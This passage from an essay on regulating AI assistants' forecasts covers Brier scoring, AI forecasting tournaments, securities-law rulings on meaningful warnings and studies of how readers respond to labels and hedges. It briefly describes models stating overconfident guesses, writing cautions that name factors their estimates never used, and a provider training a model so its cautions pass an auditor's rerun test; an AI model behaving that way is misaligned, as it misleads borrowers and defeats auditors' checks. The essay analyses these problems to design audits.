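| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

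The forecaster who said 90% scored no better than someone who always says 50%. For these outcomes the score equals 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², where p is the stated probability, so a probability 20 points too high worsens the score as much as one 20 points too low. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Calibration alone is not enough for a very good score. The forecaster who said 70% every time was perfectly calibrated but could not tell which events would happen. Another forecaster who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 20% to the three that didn't would score 0.019.

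"Rates may be cut twice by next summer" cannot be scored because it gives no probability. If the cuts do not happen, the forecast scores an excellent 0.01 if "may" meant 10%, but 0.36 if it meant 60%. If they do happen, the scores are 0.81 and 0.16. A provider that could choose the meaning afterwards would look good either way. With the directive's table, a regulator could at least treat "likely" as 67.5%, the middle of its range, whatever the outcome.

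### How well AI systems forecast now

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a Cup each season in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, describes a season in which people took the top two places and an AI system came third. By September an AI had won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems also held five of the top ten places on 20 August. Luck usually helps the winner of a fifty-question contest, but it is a less plausible explanation for all five of those places. De Neufville works with one of the companies that compete.

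Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the result is effectively a tie. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual results still favoured people slightly, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The choice of bots also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals.

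ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar picture. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports its index, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50:

| Forecaster | ForecastBench index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record) | 68.9 | 0.097 |
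| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the superforecasters and the current AI systems answered different questions. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute says that its adjustment for this difference becomes less reliable over time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

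Harford reports that AI systems forecast interest-rate decisions, the subject of sentence (3), about as well as the market does. A provider could therefore give the borrower the probability implied by market prices, with its source and date. If the provider's own model gives a very different figure, the assistant should explain why.

### Why tournament skill does not settle the matter

Most of the tournament winners are not products that borrowers use. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecaster as a general model that works through a long research process, which is slower and more expensive than an ordinary chat reply. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, and expects them to match the best people by the end of 2026. The gap may be wider, since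 untuned models score slightly below ordinary people on ForecastBench. Even if Alexander is right, a provider would have to use enough computing time on each borrower's question to get that performance.

Tournament organisers also define the event, set the deadline and ask for a probability. In a chat, the assistant has to recognise that it is making a forecast, choose what to predict and put its uncertainty into words. A model might compute a 65% chance of two interest rate cuts and still write "rates will fall", and a tournament would not detect that mistake.

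Many of the forecasts a borrower needs are also conditional, such as the chance of two cuts if inflation stays below 3%. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. The institute is preparing a new test. Until the results are available, a regulator should not assume that a system with a good record on questions like "will rates fall?" is equally good at conditional ones.

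Research on models' stated confidence is less encouraging than the tournament results. Zhang and colleagues found large gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* concludes that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right.

This evidence comes largely from questions with known answers and from numerical ratings, which assistants rarely give in ordinary conversation. A more direct study would ask current assistants questions like the borrower's, collect every forecast in the replies and check them against the outcomes. The researchers would also have to ask readers what probability they took each phrase to mean, because a borrower sees only the wording, and a good internal estimate does not help if the borrower misreads "likely" as 90%.

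### Why models guess and why they hedge

Kalai and colleagues blame right-or-wrong grading for guesses about facts, and it has the same effect on forecasts. Suppose the true chance of two cuts is 65%. If a grader awards one point for a correct prediction and nothing for "I don't know", a model that writes "there will be two cuts" earns 0.65 points on average and would gain nothing by mentioning its doubts. Kalai and colleagues compare this to exams, where a student unsure of a date may write "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn" because only a specific answer can earn the mark.

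A heavy penalty for wrong answers creates the opposite problem, because the assistant will answer only when it is nearly certain. Requiring 90% confidence may be sensible for a question about someone's birthday, but few honest forecasts about interest rates are that certain. The assistant would refuse to forecast or say only that "rates may change", although a forecast made with 65% confidence could be quite useful to the borrower. Providers have a similar reason to prefer vague wording, since they fear complaints and lawsuits. ODNI tells its analysts not to avoid difficult judgements "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong".

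The Brier score, where lower is better, discourages both overconfidence and hedging. If the true chance of two cuts is 65%, a model that writes "there will be two cuts" is in effect forecasting 100%, and its expected score is 0.35. A forecast of 50% has an expected score of 0.25, and the honest forecast of 65% has 0.2275. The honest forecast improves on 50% by only 0.0225, so the score alone is a weak incentive against hedging when an event is close to even.

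A regulator could strengthen that incentive by measuring how often an assistant gives a checkable forecast when a question calls for one, and by scoring every "may" as a 50% forecast. It would also need to account for how difficult the forecasts are, because a provider could improve its average with easy predictions, such as that the central bank will still exist next summer. One way is to compare each forecast with a simple reference for the same event, such as the probability implied by market prices. If the provider scores 0.20 and the market 0.21, the provider's forecasts are about 5% better than the publicly available market figures.

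Such a test might not change how developers train their models. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests that reward honest uncertainty is not enough while the main benchmarks, which dominate the leaderboards, still reward guessing. They want developers to change how those benchmarks are scored. A legal requirement to publish forecast scores would influence developers more than another voluntary test, but it would still compete with the leaderboards for their attention.

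### Following forecasts up

Forecasts of a listed company's results can be checked publicly, usually within months. Analysts publish estimates of the same figures, so outsiders can easily compare forecasters. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared earnings estimates from an AI company called Samaya with analysts' estimates, and Samaya's were more accurate 40 times out of 50. If the two were equally good and the results independent, the chance of Samaya doing at least that well would be less than 1 in 50,000. Companies' results in the same quarter are not fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that, but still strong.

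An assistant may make the same forecast to thousands of borrowers in private conversations that hardly anyone rereads. A borrower who remembers the forecast next summer can judge it by only one outcome and may no longer have the exact wording. Securities law can largely leave investors and journalists to check companies' forecasts because companies have to report their results anyway. A law on assistants would have to set up its own system for checking forecasts.

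It could do so by requiring each provider to log its forecasts and score a random sample. The log would need the exact wording, the five elements of the forecast, the model version and the source that will be used to check the outcome, but not the borrower's name or finances. An auditor should draw the sample before the outcomes are known, so that the provider cannot pick only forecasts that came true. The sample should also include forecasts that the assistant failed to label, since a provider could otherwise improve its score by leaving its weakest forecasts unlabeled.

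When checking an assistant's forecasts, the number of separate events matters more than the number of chats. If ten thousand borrowers hear that two interest rate cuts are 65% likely by June, they will all see the same outcome, so their chats provide only one test of the forecast. An auditor would need 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 323 independent events to estimate, within five percentage points at 95% confidence, how often events that the assistant puts at 70% happen. A central bank that meets eight times a year would take about 40 years to make that many decisions. The auditor would therefore have to combine forecasts about several central banks, house prices, unemployment and other subjects, and would learn much less about the assistant's accuracy on any one of them.

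Providers may also replace a model before its forecasts come due, so a score for December's forecasts that arrives in July may describe a model that nobody uses any more. The auditor cannot reliably test the new model on December's questions, because its training data may already contain the answers. Forecasts that come due within a few weeks could be scored sooner, but skill at predicting next month's decision may not carry over to next year's.

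An auditor can find some errors before the outcome is known. If an assistant gives a 70% chance of at least one rate cut and an 80% chance of at least two by the same date, the figures cannot both be right. An auditor could also ask the borrower's question in ten different wordings on the same day and see how much the probabilities vary. If they range from 40% to 80%, the borrower's choice of mortgage may depend on how they phrased the question.

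## Writing a caution that carries information

If there is a 65% chance of two rate cuts by next summer, a borrower who counts on them has a 35% chance of being disappointed. A caution should tell the borrower what could prevent the cuts. US courts have had to decide which warnings qualify, because the caution route in the 1995 Act protects a forecast only if "meaningful" warnings accompany it. Three appeals court decisions cover most of what judges look for.

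### A warning that never changed

In the first quarter of 2001, American Express lost $182 million on high-yield debt, which pays more interest because the issuers are more likely to default. In early May, an executive at the subsidiary that held the debt warned of further losses. Kenneth Chenault, the chief executive, asked how large the losses might be, and the subsidiary's head replied that they didn't know enough to give even a range. On 15 May, American Express nevertheless told investors it expected losses for the rest of the year to be "substantially lower" than in the first quarter. In July it announced a loss of $826 million.

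Several pages after the forecast, the company had warned that "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" could lead to further losses. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the Second Circuit found this too vague. The executives had heard about rising defaults on the bonds behind the company's own supposedly safer investments, but the warning mentioned only the sector. The court thought that even as a warning about the company's own portfolio, it meant little more than that the portfolio would lose money if it deteriorated. The company had also used the same words since January, before it reported the $182 million loss and before the May warning. The judges took this as further evidence that the company had not tailored the wording to the forecast.

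American Express still won, because the investors did not adequately allege that the executives knew the statement was false. They had to allege facts that pointed to deliberate deception at least as strongly as to any innocent explanation. The court called the question close. The executives knew they could not estimate the losses, which suggests they had no basis for calling them "substantially lower". But the company had ordered an investigation at once, the July estimate "stunned" Chenault, and the investors suggested no motive for misleading anyone. Because its warning was weak, the company spent nearly eight years in litigation, though it paid no damages.

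*Slayton* left open whether a warning can be meaningful if it omits a major risk that the company knew about. Congress wanted judges to assess warnings without examining what executives knew, but the court could not see how to identify the realistic risks without asking which ones the company knew about. It suggested that Congress clarify the point.

### Naming the risks that matter

Baxter International, a medical products company, forecast that its revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens" in 2002. That July it reported disappointing results, and its shares fell from $43 to $32. Investors alleged that it had concealed several problems, including a kidney-care division that had missed its internal budgets for years and a sterility failure that destroyed more than $10 million worth of products.

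Baxter's annual report had listed more than a dozen factors that could upset its forecasts, from interest rates and competition to regulatory developments affecting three named lines of dialysis equipment. The trial judge found this sufficient, but Judge Easterbrook (2004) reversed the decision in *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated*. He agreed that the list was not boilerplate, because it contained information specific to Baxter. But he reasoned that if this were enough, any company could list all its lines of business, add that problems might arise in any of them, and be safe "even if a precipice was in sight". Nothing yet showed that the listed factors were the main risks when Baxter made its forecast. Baxter had also left the list unchanged when it closed plants and when the sterility failure occurred. The investors could therefore proceed to discovery, and the suit was still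 running more than three years later (Easterbrook, 2007).

This standard concerns what was important when the company made the forecast. If the assistant's analysis pointed to wages as the biggest threat to the two rate cuts, a caution that mentioned only inflation was poor, even if inflation later prevents the cuts.

Easterbrook thought that investors would benefit from a range, such as growth of 8% to 18%, and from knowing the assumptions behind it. He did not read the statute as requiring either, partly because rivals could exploit the details. If Baxter had described its sterility failure and the repairs, competitors could have learned from them for free. Similar details about an assistant's forecast of a central bank's decisions would reveal no such secrets, except perhaps the provider's methods, so a legislature could reasonably require more disclosure from the assistant.

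Baxter also left its full warnings out of its press releases, and its executives often did not mention them when speaking to analysts. Easterbrook excused this because the investors claimed to have relied on the share price, which professional traders set after reading everything. He added that objecting to the omission would have been correct if an investor had relied on the statement itself. The borrower relies on the answer itself, and no trader reads the caution on the borrower's behalf, so the main reasons a forecast might fail belong in the answer, even if a link leads to the details.

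### Warning of what has already happened

In April 2007, the chief executive of Harman International told analysts that the company's plan to sell 618,000 portable navigation devices in the year to June was "proceeding". Harman had sold about 300,000 in the first nine months, including only 84,000 in the third quarter, so it needed to sell almost four times as many in the fourth quarter to meet the plan. When an analyst asked whether he still expected to pass 600,000, he said yes.

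Investors who later sued Harman said a design change in early 2007 had made the older devices in its warehouses obsolete. The company missed its target by more than 200,000 units and agreed to sell 100,000 devices for $110 less than their usual price of $350. But in September its finance chief spoke of continued "growth and expansion" in the business. In January 2008 Harman cut its earnings forecast, mainly blaming the market for these devices, and its shares fell nearly 40% in a day.

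Harman replied that it had warned investors about obsolescence "many times". Its annual report said that sales could suffer if it failed to develop new products and win customers for them, and its chief executive had mentioned growing stocks of the devices. In *In re Harman International Industries, Inc. Securities Litigation*, Judge Rogers (2015) found that, if the allegations were true, these warnings were inadequate. The growing stocks might have consisted of the latest models, and a general remark about new products did not reveal that existing ones were already obsolete. Citing an earlier case, Rogers compared the warnings to a hiker telling a companion that there might be a ditch ahead while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away. By September Harman had missed its sales target, but its warnings were essentially the same as in April. The company settled in 2017 for $28.25 million,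 according to Cohen Milstein's *In re Harman International Industries, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a summary by the investors' lawyers.

The SEC had argued similarly in *Slayton* that American Express warned its portfolio might deteriorate when it had already begun to. The Second Circuit rejected the argument because the executives knew only that the portfolio would very likely get worse, which was still a prediction. Under these rulings, "could" is misleading for something that has happened but may be acceptable for something almost certain to happen. An assistant can avoid this problem by stating how likely the risk is.

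*Harman* is easier to apply to AI than many securities cases, because Rogers decided the point without considering what the executives knew. It was enough that the warnings were misleading in light of facts already established. Likewise, a model's warning that inflation "could" rise would mislead the borrower if inflation had already risen, even if the model's training data ended before it did.

### Four tests and three cautions

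Together the decisions suggest four tests for an assistant's caution:

- It is specific to this forecast.
- It names the main reasons the forecast could fail.
- It changes when the relevant facts change.
- It does not present a known problem as a mere possibility.

Sentence (3), "Two rate cuts are likely by next summer", might carry this caution: "This forecast will probably be wrong if inflation rebounds above 3%. It uses inflation figures up to October 2026."

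| Caution | Specific | Names the main reasons | Changes with the facts | No known problem presented as a possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes" | No | No | No | Fails if the provider's tests already show that its rate forecasts are poor |
| "Forecasts are uncertain" | No | No | No | Fails if the central bank has already ruled out cuts |
| Inflation rebound, with the date of the data | Yes | Partly | Only if the provider keeps it up to date | Passes while inflation remains below 3% |

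The borrower can't learn what to watch for from "AI can make mistakes" or "Forecasts are uncertain." The first warning would apply equally to a recipe. The second identifies (3) as a forecast, but a label already does that, and the same words would fit a prediction about house prices or the weather.

The third caution clearly passes the first test, but it is less clear whether it passes the second. In the previous section's example, there is an 80% chance that inflation stays below 3%, in which case the chance of two cuts is 75%. If inflation doesn't stay below 3%, the chance of two cuts is 25%. The overall chance that the bank doesn't cut twice is therefore 35%, of which 0.2 × 75% = 15 percentage points come from high inflation and 0.8 × 25% = 20 points from cases where inflation stays low. Inflation may well be the largest single reason for failure, but a borrower who watches only inflation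 will miss more than half of the cases. If the next most important reason is wages, a better caution would be: "There is a 20% chance that inflation rises above 3%, which would reduce the chance of two cuts to 25%. Even if it stays below 3%, the bank may wait because wages are rising fast. The latest inflation figures used are for October 2026."

Applying the last two tests requires information beyond the caution itself. If the November figures show inflation at 3.2%, an assistant still warning that inflation could rebound above 3% fails both, much as Harman did in September. An auditor could compare the cautions an assistant gives just before and just after important data come out. Unchanged wording is a bad sign only if something relevant has changed. The assistant usually cannot correct an answer the borrower has already read, but the date at least shows the borrower which figures the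 answer missed.

### Whether the safe harbor produced better warnings

Since 2005 the SEC has required companies to describe their most significant risks in a separate section of the annual report. Many of the warnings that companies rely on in court come from this section. Official guidance calls for short, specific descriptions. In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), Cazier, McMullin and Treu tested whether judges treat such descriptions more favorably.

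The researchers examined 144 lawsuits in which a judge had ruled on a company's warnings, covering 231 annual reports. They used software to count the words in each risk section and measure the share that named particular people, places, organisations, dates or amounts. They then compared each company with its most similar competitor. Judges were less likely to find longer, less specific warnings inadequate. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile for length reduced the probability of an unfavourable ruling by 7.6%, and the same move for lack of specificity reduced it by 13.7%.

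These are correlations among companies that investors had already sued, and counting names is a crude way to measure how informative a warning is. For example, "Demand may fall in France, Germany and Italy" contains three names but little information. The effect of length also weakened when the researchers accounted for the subjects that the warnings covered. But the judges' opinions suggest why longer warnings might help. Judges who found warnings inadequate most often said that the company had left out an important risk, and one judge praised a risk section for running to more than eight pages. A company can therefore protect itself by listing more risks, and has little to gain from removing any. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* quotes a corporate lawyer who compares risk factors to "a free insurance policy".

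In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, Nelson and Pritchard (2007) found the same one-way pattern before most companies had much experience with the 2005 requirement. Companies added warnings when their risk of being sued rose, but did not remove them when it fell. The threat of lawsuits did improve some of the text, since companies at greater risk updated their warnings more and wrote them more readably.

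The SEC's own reviews do little to discourage boilerplate. Cazier, McMullin and Treu also studied 33,725 annual observations of companies. In 1,607 of them, the SEC had sent the company a letter questioning its risk section. Companies whose wording resembled their industry's standard text were slightly less likely to receive a letter, although the difference between the lower and upper quartiles was only about 0.5%. A regulator that judged each assistant's cautions against its competitors' might likewise encourage them all to use the same text.

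Some warnings carry information. Hope, Hu and Lu found in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* that share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk sections. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that updated their risk factors during the year were more likely to report extremely disappointing earnings later. *Risk Factor Disclosures* (2023) found that shares in companies that made such updates also earned lower returns afterwards, which suggests that investors had not fully absorbed the news at first. If professional investors overlook a changed paragraph in a quarterly report, a borrower would probably miss a changed warning in a long list.

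The safe harbor appears to offer some protection in practice. *When are Firms Sued for Qualitative Disclosures?* (Cazier, Merkley and Treu, 2020) found that optimistic language was less closely linked to lawsuits in forward-looking statements than in other statements. But companies seem to obtain this protection partly with text that investors find unhelpful. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested moving risks common to all industries into a shared list outside annual reports, or creating a new safe harbor (Foley & Lardner, *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, 2026). A shared list would suit assistants well. Standing warnings could go on one page, leaving room beside each forecast for the two or three reasons that matter most. Limiting the number of reasons would also stop providers from adding risks indefinitely, which takes them even less effort than it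 takes companies.

### When a model writes the caution

Writing a specific warning usually takes lawyers' and managers' time and gives information to rivals, so readers can treat the warning as some evidence that somebody considered the risk. Suppose that half of all companies are careful and always write tailored warnings, while only 20% of the careless ones do. The chance that a company with a tailored warning is careful is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. If tailored text takes no effort and reveals nothing to rivals, and every careless company produces it too, the warning is no longer evidence of care and the chance falls back to 50%.

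Language models can produce tailored text with almost no effort. If asked why two rate cuts might not happen, almost any model will mention inflation, wages and oil prices, whether or not those factors influenced its 65% estimate. The result would look specific enough to pass the first test. Closer reading won't show whether the factors mattered, because a plausible invention can look identical to an answer based on evidence. Asking the model whether inflation affected its estimate only produces more text of the same kind.

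A better check is to change a named factor and see whether the forecast moves. An auditor could do this in four steps:

1. Run the original question again several times, using the same model version and documents, and record the average forecast and how much it varies.
2. Change one named factor in the documents, for example by raising inflation from 2.5% to 3.5%, and run the question again in new conversations that do not include the original caution.
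3. Repeat this for the other named factors, and for some important ones that the caution left out.
4. Compare the changes in the forecast with the reasons that the caution gave.

Suppose the average forecast starts at 65% and falls to 25% with higher inflation. The model is evidently using inflation, so inflation belonged in the caution. If the caution also named a coming election, but changing the election date moves the forecast only to 64%, the model probably wasn't relying on the election. If faster wage growth, which the caution didn't mention, lowers the forecast to 40%, the caution left out something important.

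Small changes may be noise. If individual forecasts vary with a standard deviation of five points and the auditor runs each version 20 times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5 × √(2/20), or about 1.6 points. A one-point change would therefore be too small to distinguish from noise, but a 40-point change would be unmistakable. The auditor also has to change the documents consistently, because if they give inflation as 3.5% in one place and 2.5% in another, the model may be reacting to the contradiction.

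The auditor should weight the size of each change by how likely the factor is to occur, as in the inflation calculation above. A war might reduce the chance of two cuts to 5%, but if the probability of war is only 1%, it hardly belongs among the main reasons.

This kind of test could answer the question that troubled the court in *Slayton*. An auditor can rerun a model with one fact changed, if the provider has kept the model version and the documents it used. Judges cannot do this with an executive's decision, so they have to infer which risks mattered from emails, testimony and the timing of events. Regulators therefore have an easier task here than in securities law, because they can measure the main risks behind a forecast without asking what anyone knew.

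The test shows only which factors affect the model's forecast, and these may not be the ones that affect the outcome. A model may give too much weight to inflation and ignore wages, in which case its caution would accurately describe a mistaken forecast. Outcomes can reveal this over time. Suppose an auditor collects 40 separate forecasts that each gave an event a 65% chance and warned that a particular risk would reduce it to 25%. If the risk occurred in all 40 cases, about 10 of the events should have happened. If about 26 happened, which is 65% of 40, the risks made no difference and the cautions gave readers no useful information.

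A provider could also train its model to react strongly to whatever its cautions usually mention, so that the cautions pass the rerun test. That would make the model's forecasts less accurate, which should worsen their scores. Auditors should therefore publish the caution test results alongside the forecast scores.

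## What readers do with labels and warnings

A provider could label all six sentences of the mortgage answer correctly and attach an excellent caution to the forecast without changing what the borrower does. Nobody seems to have tested the exact scheme proposed for assistants, which would mark facts, forecasts and opinions separately. Researchers have tested several similar measures, including disclaimers on company forecasts, hedged answers, coloured words, source links and true-or-false labels on headlines.

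### Investors and disclaimers

Asay and Hales (2018), in *Disclaiming the Future*, ran two experiments with people who were not professional investors. In the first, 241 people read an earnings release from an unnamed large company, which reported disappointing results but included optimistic statements about recovery. One group's release also had a 120-word disclaimer about those statements. That group expressed less enthusiasm about the company's future results, so they had evidently understood the warning, but they hardly used it when estimating what the company was worth. Their estimates were very similar to the other group's.

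In the second experiment, 200 people imagined that the same statements had persuaded them to buy more shares, and that they had lost money when the company missed its forecasts. The researchers told some that managers had believed the forecasts and others that managers had known the company could not meet them. According to Governance Intelligence's *Report raises concerns over legal disclaimers* (2018), the disclaimer made no difference to whether people felt entitled to compensation if managers had been honest, but if managers had lied, people felt more entitled when their release had carried no disclaimer. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) quotes the researchers' conclusion that disclaimers give such investors "little protection from the economic harm" of relying too much on forecasts.

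No replication seems to have been published, and the experiments used only one company's release. Asay and Hales suggest that disclaimers might work better if they were written in plain English and attached to particular forecasts, but they did not test that. Their first experiment is still a good reason to measure decisions instead of comprehension, because a borrower may agree that "outputs may be inaccurate" and still budget for the two rate cuts an assistant forecast.

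### Hedged answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four right, and a fourth group had no AI. For two of the groups with AI, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

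| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge reduced agreement with the AI and improved accuracy. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance. People without the AI did at least as well as anyone, probably because 93% of their answers drew on their own web searches, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged AI answers.

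The hedges helped even though the researchers placed them at random, which meant that a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. People in the first-person group were almost as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), which suggests that the hedges made them warier of the whole system. General wariness helps when an AI is wrong half the time, but it could easily do harm when an assistant is usually right. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again, which gives providers a commercial reason to avoid such hedges.

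Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for many introductory phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% after "I am sure it's". The figure was also 84% for "It's most likely it's", so the "likely" in sentence (3) may do very little to make a borrower more cautious. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so only the large gaps are reliable.

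*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined whether ordinary explanations tell readers when to doubt an answer. Its 301 participants read answers from three models, all now old, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

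People trusted answers worded "I am not sure" less than those worded "I am somewhat sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore used existing data to simulate an assistant whose wording always matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match that confidence, and in those, readers' estimates were noticeably closer to the truth. No group actually used an assistant that worked this way.

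Specific cautions need more words than "AI can make mistakes", so the effect of length is a concern for them. But the experiment varied the length of explanations of an answer and did not test a list of reasons why a forecast might fail. A borrower could read such a list as reasons to doubt the forecast, or as a sign that the assistant prepared it carefully.

### Marks inside an answer

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) came closest to testing sentence labels in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half the answers were wrong. One group saw plain answers. The other groups also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as a single score for the whole answer, a separate score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

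Shading words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% for plain answers to 73.0%. Scoring each step did not change agreement, but people checked less. They opened a link for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

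A labelling rule could plausibly repeat the study's result for steps. A borrower who sees a mark beside every sentence may feel that someone has already checked the answer. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers displayed scores that the model had largely assigned to itself, and deliberately kept overconfident ones to reflect current practice. A label based on a lookup would be more informative. With only 48 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

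*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) directly compared marks with a general notice. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, so the researchers could see who gave up a good answer for bad advice and who ignored good advice. The advice came with a standing disclaimer, with highlighting on uncertain words, as a hint without a direct answer, or with nothing added.

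These interventions reduced reliance on bad advice, but mostly by reducing reliance on all advice. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to tell which advice to follow, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, which weakens the case for labels. This may be partly because highlighting shows where a model's choice of word was uncertain, which most readers have no reason to understand. A label such as "unchecked claim" is probably much easier to interpret, but this has not been tested.

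Highlighting an AI's confidence in colour can also make readers trust its answers less. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people, representative of US adults, answers to nine search questions. Some saw low-confidence text highlighted in orange, and others also saw high-confidence text highlighted in green. Both versions reduced trust compared with the same text unmarked, although the version with green reduced it less. People also spent less time on highlighted answers. One of the questions where trust fell was about government policy on inflation, which is close to the borrower's subject. Lower trust is a loss when the answer is accurate, but Li and Aral measured only trust and willingness to share an answer, not whether the trust was deserved.

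### Links, passages and explanations

In the same experiment, adding source links raised trust. Broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones, even though people who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the answer. A "verified" mark would probably raise trust too, because readers would make the same assumption that somebody had checked the answer.

Showing the evidence seems to work better. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to judge AI-generated answers about a document using retrieved passages, an AI-written explanation or only the full document. The passages and explanations both saved time, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the full document may be better for complicated ones. For sentence (1), the provider could therefore show the line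 from the central bank's announcement next to the label, so that the borrower can check the sentence against it without leaving the chat.

People will read evidence if checking is their task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim and only three people opened none. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to catch persuasive but misleading explanations. Borrowers who want a mortgage have a different task in mind. In Kim and colleagues' study, people clicked a link for only about a third of the AI's answers, although they reported using the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some had apparently read only the link titles.

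### What an unmarked sentence comes to mean

When some statements are marked, readers also draw conclusions from the absence of a mark. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their first study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false ones. The warning lowered belief in the marked headlines by about three points out of 100 and raised belief in the unmarked ones by about one point, whether they were true or false.

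The second study used bolder stamps and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps. Another saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third group also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
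| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | about 40% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, a stamp reduced sharing of a false headline by 13.7 points, but people shared unstamped false headlines 6.4 points more. If those effects stayed the same at other rates of checking, stamps would reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only when more than about 32% of them were stamped (6.4 / (13.7 + 6.4)). When "TRUE" stamps were added, people shared unstamped headlines slightly less than when there were no stamps at all.

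A "verified" mark should make a careful reader trust unmarked text less. In the earlier example, 70 of the 88 sentences the automatic checker left unlabelled were false, so this lower trust would be justified. But this holds only if the checker tried to verify those sentences. If it never looks up lenders' prices, the missing mark on sentence (2) is no evidence against Lender X.

Less careful readers may do the opposite and trust the whole answer because one part is marked as verified. Trust may spread more easily in the mortgage answer than among headlines, because its six sentences all come from one assistant, while headlines come from many publishers. Li and Aral found that even invalid links raised trust in an entire reply. Pennycook and colleagues had no group that saw only "TRUE" stamps, so their results don't show which reaction would be stronger. Kim and colleagues' data give a faint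 hint that unmarked AI answers can also gain trust. In the group that saw impersonal hedges, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers, compared with 80.9% in the group that saw no hedges. However, the researchers did not test that difference, and the group that saw first-person hedges showed no such increase.

Explaining the marks helps but is not enough. Pennycook and colleagues told the third group that unchecked headlines would carry no stamp, and 16% still thought the unstamped ones had passed a check. Printing "unchecked claim" on (2) would make that mistake less likely than leaving it blank would.

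### Repetition

A borrower who asks ten questions a day and gets six labelled sentences in each answer will see more than 20,000 labels a year. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, requested a veto of New York's notice bill, arguing that users ignore warnings they see too often. It cited a 2019 study of cookie consent notices and a 2023 review of nurses' fatigue with equipment alarms.

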